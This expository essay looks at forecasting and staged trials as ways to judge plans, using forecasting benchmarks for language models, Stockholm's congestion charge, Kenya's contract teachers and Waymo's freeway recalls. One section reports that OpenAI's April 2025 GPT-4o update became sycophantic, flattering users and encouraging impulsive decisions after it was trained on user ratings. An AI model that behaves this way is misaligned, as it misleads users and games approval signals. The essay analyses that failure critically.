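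Even with forecasts of this kind, ordinary scoring can reward a lie. In one of Boeken and colleagues' examples, the first of two actions has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the first action chosen and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for the first and 25% for the second gets the second chosen and expects a better score of about 0.19, because a 25% chance is easier to predict than an even one. The forecast for the second action is also correct, so the forecaster builds up an excellent record even though the lie halves the chance of success.

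Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules in general have this kind of problem, and they offer two remedies. The first is to pay forecasters mainly for the success of the action, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, if success pays £100 and the bonus is at most £10, honesty earns at least £50 on average and the lie earns at most £35. The decision maker must know that the options differ by more than the bonus is worth. The second remedy corrects the score for how unpredictable the result was, but it needs at least two results from each action the decision maker takes, and a council with one charge has only one.

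### Testing forecasts on worlds that can be replayed

The real world has only one timeline, so Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts in simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran each world to a certain point and saved it. A language model then read a report on the world's state and history and made forecasts. The researchers replayed the world 1,000 times from the saved point with different random numbers. If an event happened in 300 of the replays, its true probability was about 30%, and a forecast of 50% received a penalty of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The score doesn't depend on which future happens, which removes most of the luck that makes a single real forecast hard to grade.

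Lee and colleagues tested 24 models in three simulators, including an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. In that game's questions about rare events, the average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Answering 5% every time would have beaten all of them, though that baseline had an advantage because none of these events had a true probability above 5%. More capable models overestimated less. A council that asks a model with this bias to list everything that could go wrong may reject a sound plan because of very unlikely dangers.

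The second simulator, the strategy game FreeCiv, tested conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In the new test, the models made a forecast, were given one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often the wrong size. For example, if the true probability rises from 40% to 50% and a model moves its forecast from 40% to 70%, the new forecast is further from the truth than the old one. On average, the models' second forecasts were about as accurate as their first, and only seven of the 24 models improved overall.

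The third simulator tested interventional forecasts, using an epidemic in a region of 5,000 people. The models were given data from the first 20 days and told that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. They had to forecast new infections by day 40 and by day 60. All 23 models that answered every question beat a benchmark that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to be more accurate. The average excess error rose from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60. Without the vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used just the figures in the report.

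This is encouraging, but the models had an easier task than the council's forecasters. The researchers told them that the vaccine made each exposure 95% less likely to cause infection, so they only had to work out the consequences. The council doesn't know how strongly drivers will react to the charge, and that is most of what it wants to find out. The researchers also gave the vaccine to the simulated population regardless of how severe the epidemic was, so the results don't show whether the models would have avoided blaming a plan for the crises in which governments use it.

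The models might have scored higher with more reasoning, since Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, or a small limit on the amount of reasoning. The models were also given only a written report, whereas the replays started from the complete state of the world, so some of the error was unavoidable.

At least one of the errors also appears in real data. The researchers asked models for a figure that the outcome should exceed no more than a quarter of the time. Outcomes exceeded that figure 55.8% of the time in FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles cases made 20 weeks ahead. If the council asks a model for a cautious estimate of how many cars will park just outside the boundary, the estimate may still be much too low.

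### Forecasting policies with known results

Researchers can also ask models about real policies whose effects are already known. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies from published studies in economics and social science. For some questions the models had to answer yes or no, and for others they had to choose whether the policy had caused an increase, a decrease or no significant change. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% right overall, and the other three got between 67.6% and 79.8%.

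Asking the models to think step by step helped less when the result was surprising. On the questions about direction, it raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the effect was what most people would expect, but by only 13.8 points when it was the opposite. One of the hardest questions was about day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into a service they could pay for. Across all models and types of prompt, only 39% of answers to this question were right.

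Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Accuracy was 80.8% for a plain question but 57.1% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. A council that tells a model what its consultants think before asking for a forecast may therefore get one that just repeats their opinion.

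The 96.3% is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.2 would predict the effects of a new policy, because the test deliberately used well-known studies that were probably in the models' training data. The models did no better on the more frequently cited studies, which He takes as a sign that they weren't just recalling the results. But even the less cited studies were well known enough to be included in the test, so the models may have seen all of them. Vivalt's test avoided this problem by using newer papers.

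Vivalt also asked for the size of each effect, which matters more to the council than the direction. Almost everyone already expects a £5 charge to reduce traffic. The budget works if traffic falls by 4%, and the traffic forecast is right if it falls by 20%, but "decrease" would be the correct answer in both cases.

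## What does carrying out a plan in stages reveal, and what does it miss?

The council could run its charge for a few months and count the cars to find out whether it cuts traffic by 4% or by 20%. The result would show how real drivers respond, without relying on a simulator that might be wrong about them. But any harm would also be real. A staged rollout limits that harm by starting on a small scale and expanding only if the results allow.

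### Ways to start small

A pilot involves trying the plan in one place and comparing results before and after. Suppose the council charges drivers in one district for three months, and daily traffic there falls from 10,000 cars to 8,500. The charge may have caused the fall, but so may a rise in fuel prices. If traffic in a similar district without a charge fell from 10,000 to 9,500 over the same months, then about 500 of the 1,500-car fall would probably have happened anyway, and the charge probably caused the other 1,000.

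That comparison is fair only if the two districts would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the council may have picked the first one because it had good buses. A randomised trial assigns the plan by lot, so the groups differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. The result shows what happens when someone deliberately carries out the plan, which is what an interventional forecast tries to predict. Two districts are far too few for such a trial, and few cities have dozens they could use.

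A stepped introduction suits a council that plans to charge drivers in every district but can't start everywhere at once. The districts start charging one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If traffic falls in each of four districts just after charging starts there, fuel prices are a poor explanation, because they would have had to rise in each district around its own starting date.

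Both designs give wrong estimates when the plan affects places that don't have it yet. If 300 drivers avoid the charge by cutting through the comparison district, traffic there falls only to 9,800, and the charge seems to have removed 1,300 cars from the first district instead of 1,000.

Software companies often release a new version gradually, to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and keep the old version ready in case they have to go back to it. This works best if the company decides beforehand which results will make it go back, since people who have just launched something tend to find reasons to put off going back.

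In all of these designs, planners should use the stated reason to decide what to measure, and they have to decide before the plan starts. If the council expects drivers to switch to buses, it needs to ask drivers how they travel both before and after the charge begins, because it can't go back to do the first survey later.

### What a clean record rules out

Small stages reveal common failures much better than rare ones. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

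(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this clean record if one trial in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 300 trials without a failure, a plan that will run a million times a year could still fail up to 10,000 times a year. This bound is too optimistic if the trials aren't independent, as with 300 days of a bus service that a single strike could stop. If the council changes the plan, it should also restart the count, since the earlier trials tested a different plan.

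### Stockholm turns its charge on, off and on again

Stockholm tried its congestion charge over the full area for a limited time. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed a line around the inner city in either direction on a weekday. Planners set the price to cut traffic across the line by 10% to 15%. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that the fall settled at about 22% during charging hours. Delays on the main roads into and out of the centre fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon.

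The planners had also used a transport model to forecast the effects. *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) found that the model had predicted the fall in traffic, the rise in public transport use and the effects on roads around the city well enough to be useful. The paper's 2012 version (Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues) found that the model did considerably better than experts' unaided judgement, but failed to predict how much queuing times would fall. A council that relied on such a model would have forecast the number of cars roughly correctly but greatly underestimated the benefit to drivers.

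Traffic rose again as soon as the trial ended, and fell again when the charge returned in August 2007. The table, based on Eliasson's figures, compares weekday traffic across the line with its 2005 level.

| Period | Charge | Change in traffic since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2006 | Yes | −21.0% |
| August 2006 to August 2007 | No | −5% to −10% |
| Rest of 2007 | Yes | −18.7% |
| 2010 | Yes | −18.7% |
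| 2013 | Yes | −22.1% |

Introducing the charge, removing it and bringing it back is about as close as a city can come to replaying a position with a different move. Any other explanation for the changes in traffic would need a cause that began in January 2006, stopped in August and resumed a year later. But removing the charge didn't fully restore the original position. Traffic stayed 5% to 10% lower than before the charge began, perhaps because some people had formed new habits, although roadworks and faulty equipment make that figure uncertain.

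The trial also tested the reason that the council gives for its own charge. Researchers surveyed the same people before and during the trial to estimate what had happened to the missing car trips. These are the estimates for charging hours:

| What happened to the trip | Car trips |
|---|---|
| A commuter switched to public transport | 36,000 |
| A shopping, leisure or other private trip went elsewhere or didn't happen | 22,000 |
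| A delivery, taxi or other professional trip disappeared | 20,000 |
| A driver took the free bypass | 3,000 |
| A commuter drove at another time | 2,000 |

Only 43% of the missing trips moved to public transport, which in Stockholm includes a large metro. "Drivers will switch to buses" would therefore have explained less than half of the missing trips, even though the charge worked. Eliasson advises caution with these estimates, because seasonal changes are hard to separate from the effects of the charge. The estimates would also be hard to repeat later. About two thirds of the drivers who cross the line on a given day do so three days a week or less, and after a few years it's often impossible to say how these drivers have changed their habits.

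Stockholm started parts of the plan on different dates, which helps to separate their effects. Soederholm notes in *Evaluation of the Stockholm taxation trial* that the city's 14 new direct bus lines began in August 2005, more than four months before the charge. Queues were slightly shorter that October than in April, as they usually are, so the buses alone seem to have done little to reduce them. The 2006 trial never tested the charge without the extra buses, so it couldn't show how well the charge would have worked by itself.

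Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013, provides a further test. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) found that many effects were similar, although people there used public transport much less. West, Börjesson and Engelson report that the forecasts were close at peak hours but underestimated the fall in traffic at other times. Many of these studies share authors, so they are not fully independent, but the traffic counts from before, during and after the trial leave little doubt about the main result.

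### A plan that worked for a charity but not for the government

In 2009, the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for schools to hire teachers on short contracts outside the civil service. Extra teachers would make classes smaller, and teachers who needed to earn a new contract would have a reason to work hard. Earlier trials, some run by charities, had given good results.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same results. The researchers randomly assigned 192 primary schools to three groups of 64. The first group got no extra teacher, the second could hire one through the charity World Vision Kenya, and the third could hire one through the government on the same terms. After 17 months, the researchers compared pupils' scores in English and mathematics, measured in standard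 deviations.

| Effect on test scores | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for schools' scores before the trial | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Without adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.18 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 57% of it, while 0.02 is practically nothing. But the gap depends heavily on the adjustment. By chance, the government's schools had somewhat higher scores at the start, so their unadjusted results look better than they should. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level when they compare each school with its own earlier results, but not in the version shown in the table. This is decent evidence of a gap, though weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

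The researchers had also measured enough to test the reasons. Class sizes fell by about the same amount in both groups, only about 10%, which could be due to chance, so smaller classes can't explain why only the charity's teachers made a clear difference. The other reason, that teachers work harder when their next contract depends on it, fits better because something had weakened that incentive in the government's schools.

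In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government gave in to political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued, led a strike and, in September 2011, won permanent jobs for all 18,000. The teachers in the trial weren't part of this deal, but those who worked for the government may have expected to benefit from it. About 38% of them thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's teachers. In the government's schools, the effect on test scores was roughly 0.3 lower if the teacher had been in contact with the union. There was no such difference in the charity's schools.

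Bold and colleagues estimate that the political conflict accounts for about half of the gap. The evidence for this is mostly correlational, since the study did not randomly assign which teachers would meet the union. The government also paid its teachers later, with an average delay of three months instead of two, and made fewer visits to check on them.

A charity that employs a few dozen teachers gives a union little reason to strike, so a small trial would not have revealed the conflict however carefully the charity ran it. This trial revealed it only because the government expanded the scheme before the trial ended. Similarly, shopkeepers may ignore a pilot of the council's charge on two streets but organise against a charge on the whole centre.

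Some benefits may also appear only at full scale. Stockholm's congestion charge shortened queues in the centre, so traffic no longer backed up onto roads far outside it. A pilot that removed only a few cars from one road might have left the queue in place and made the charge look useless.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version had become sycophantic, which means that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company had made before release:

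| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The 3/n bound would not have helped, because the fault wasn't rare. A trial with many more users would probably have given stronger evidence that they liked the update.

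The trial used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the update had added a reward based on those same ratings to the model's training. Part of the trial was therefore checking whether the model had learned to win users' approval, as it had been trained to do. An independent measure, such as whether the model still told users when they were wrong, would have been more useful.

OpenAI had also tested the changes in the update one at a time. Each looked beneficial, but the company thinks that together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Starting the parts of a plan separately, as Stockholm did, shows what each part does alone, but someone still has to test them together.

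The release reached all users before OpenAI noticed a problem. It began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday, but OpenAI did not see that something was wrong until Sunday. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the company had paused for a week at 5% of users, it might have found the problem while most people still had the old version, provided someone was looking for it.

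OpenAI says it will now test for sycophancy, sometimes offer volunteers an early version, and block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when the trial with users looks good. Each of these steps can also delay a good update.

### A strong average and a fault that came back

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, expanded more gradually. It drove on freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. A year later, it had begun offering them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California also requires separate permits for each stage: testing with a driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with the first permit and six with the second.

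Waymo's overall record is strong. According to company figures reported in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

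Even so, Waymo had to stop its freeway rides twice in 2026:

- **April.** On two days, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into construction zones.
- **May and June.** Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It then recalled about 4,000 cars over 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports.
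- **Late July.** It began to bring the rides back gradually.
- **November.** Three cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

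An average over 270 million miles can hide a fault that appears only in one unusual situation. To learn how its cars handle closed freeways, Waymo has to count closures rather than miles. Suppose one freeway ride in 1,000 meets a closure. Waymo would need 300,000 rides to meet 300 closures, and the cars would have to handle all 300 without a mistake to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Even 270 million miles are too few for the rarest accidents, because if a certain kind of crash had never happened in that distance, the 3/n bound would still allow one every 90 million miles.

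Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua quotes, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which means many of those miles were driven by earlier versions. Some of the earlier miles are still useful, since most of what a car has to do on an ordinary street stays the same. But the miles from before the summer are a poor guide to whether the summer's corrections worked.

Those corrections depended on an explanation of what had gone wrong. The June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, attributes the problem to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. According to California's regulators, the cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections. Waymo may have misidentified the cause or fixed it incompletely. Either way, the return to freeways tested the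 explanation in a way that reading it could not.

The stages did limit the damage. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

### Slow effects and steps that can't be undone

Some effects take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Stockholm at first exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from its congestion charge. Such cars made up 3% of the total in 2006 and 15% in 2009, and several studies attribute much of the increase to the exemption. A seven-month trial could not have shown this, because few people replace a car so quickly. The exemption ended for newly sold cars in 2009, on the grounds that it had succeeded in getting such cars onto the market. It ended for all cars in 2012, and traffic then fell further.

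Slow effects can also be good. After allowing for outside factors, Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that the charge was reducing traffic slightly more after five years than at first. People have more ways to adapt over several years than over seven months.

A longer trial can catch effects that a short one misses, but it makes the comparison less reliable. OpenAI, quoted in the software developer Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the first months of its charge, Stockholm could compare traffic with the year before. After five years, fuel prices, employment and the number of cars had all changed, so researchers had to calculate what traffic would have been without the charge. The council would face the same trade-off, because the effects it most wants to know about, such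 as where firms open, are also the hardest to attribute to the charge.

Longer trials also delay the benefits of good plans. Suppose the charge is worth £20 million a year to the city if it works and costs it £10 million a year if it doesn't. A council planning for ten years could commit for the whole period, test the charge on a tenth of the city for a year and extend it only if it works, or start everywhere and withdraw the charge after a year if it fails. With a 60% chance of success, the small test brings an average of 0.6 × £2 million − 0.4 × £1 million = £0.8 million in the first year and 0.6 × £180 million = £108 million over the other nine.

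| Chance that the charge works | Commit for ten years | Small test first | Start everywhere, withdraw if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −£10 million | £54 million | £53 million |
| 60% | £80 million | £109 million | £116 million |
| 95% | £185 million | £173 million | £190 million |

The small test is better than committing unless the council is already at least 85% sure that the charge will work. Starting everywhere is better still for most plans, provided that the council really can withdraw, and it also reveals effects that appear only at full scale. Stockholm ran this kind of trial. The arithmetic assumes that a year is long enough to find out whether the charge works and that withdrawing it costs nothing, so it makes both kinds of trial look better than they are.

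Some steps can't be reversed. In Stockholm, the charge returned as part of a ten-year deal worth about €10 billion, which set aside its income for a new bypass. The trial had tested only the cameras, which the city could turn off overnight, and not the motorway, which would be permanent. A council can delay such steps by hiring buses before it builds a depot for them, or by painting a bus lane before it moves the kerb. But temporary versions often cost more to run, and they may be a poor test, because people who suspect the buses will soon be withdrawn have little reason to sell their cars.

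### Trials that the planner can make look good

A planner who runs a trial can choose the place, the people, the measure and when to stop. In Kenya, the charity and the government selected the districts, partly according to where the charity had offices. Drawing lots among the schools made the comparison within those districts fair. But the charity had staff in only a small fraction of the country's districts, and the trial couldn't show how it would do in the others.

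Opponents can choose the sample as well. In September 2006, 53% of voters in the city of Stockholm voted to keep the charge. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and a majority of all the votes combined was against it. But according to Eliasson, only municipalities where polls already showed a majority against the charge held these extra votes.

Picking the best of several versions of a plan brings back the winner's curse. Bold and colleagues also varied how much teachers earned, who hired them, and whether parents' committees were trained to supervise them. The government's best version raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, but only four schools had it, so much of that figure may be luck. A government that picked this version should expect a smaller effect and test it again in new schools. Kenya's national scheme left out the training for committees, so even a reliable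 result for the best version would have been weak evidence about the plan the government carried out.

The council can make its trial harder to manipulate by publishing the district, the measures and the end date before it starts, and by having someone else count the cars. It can also let someone else decide when to stop. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving will last until the company shows regulators that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, so Waymo can't end the ban by announcing that its latest correction has worked. But if the regulators are too cautious, passengers will lose a service that may be safer than driving themselves.
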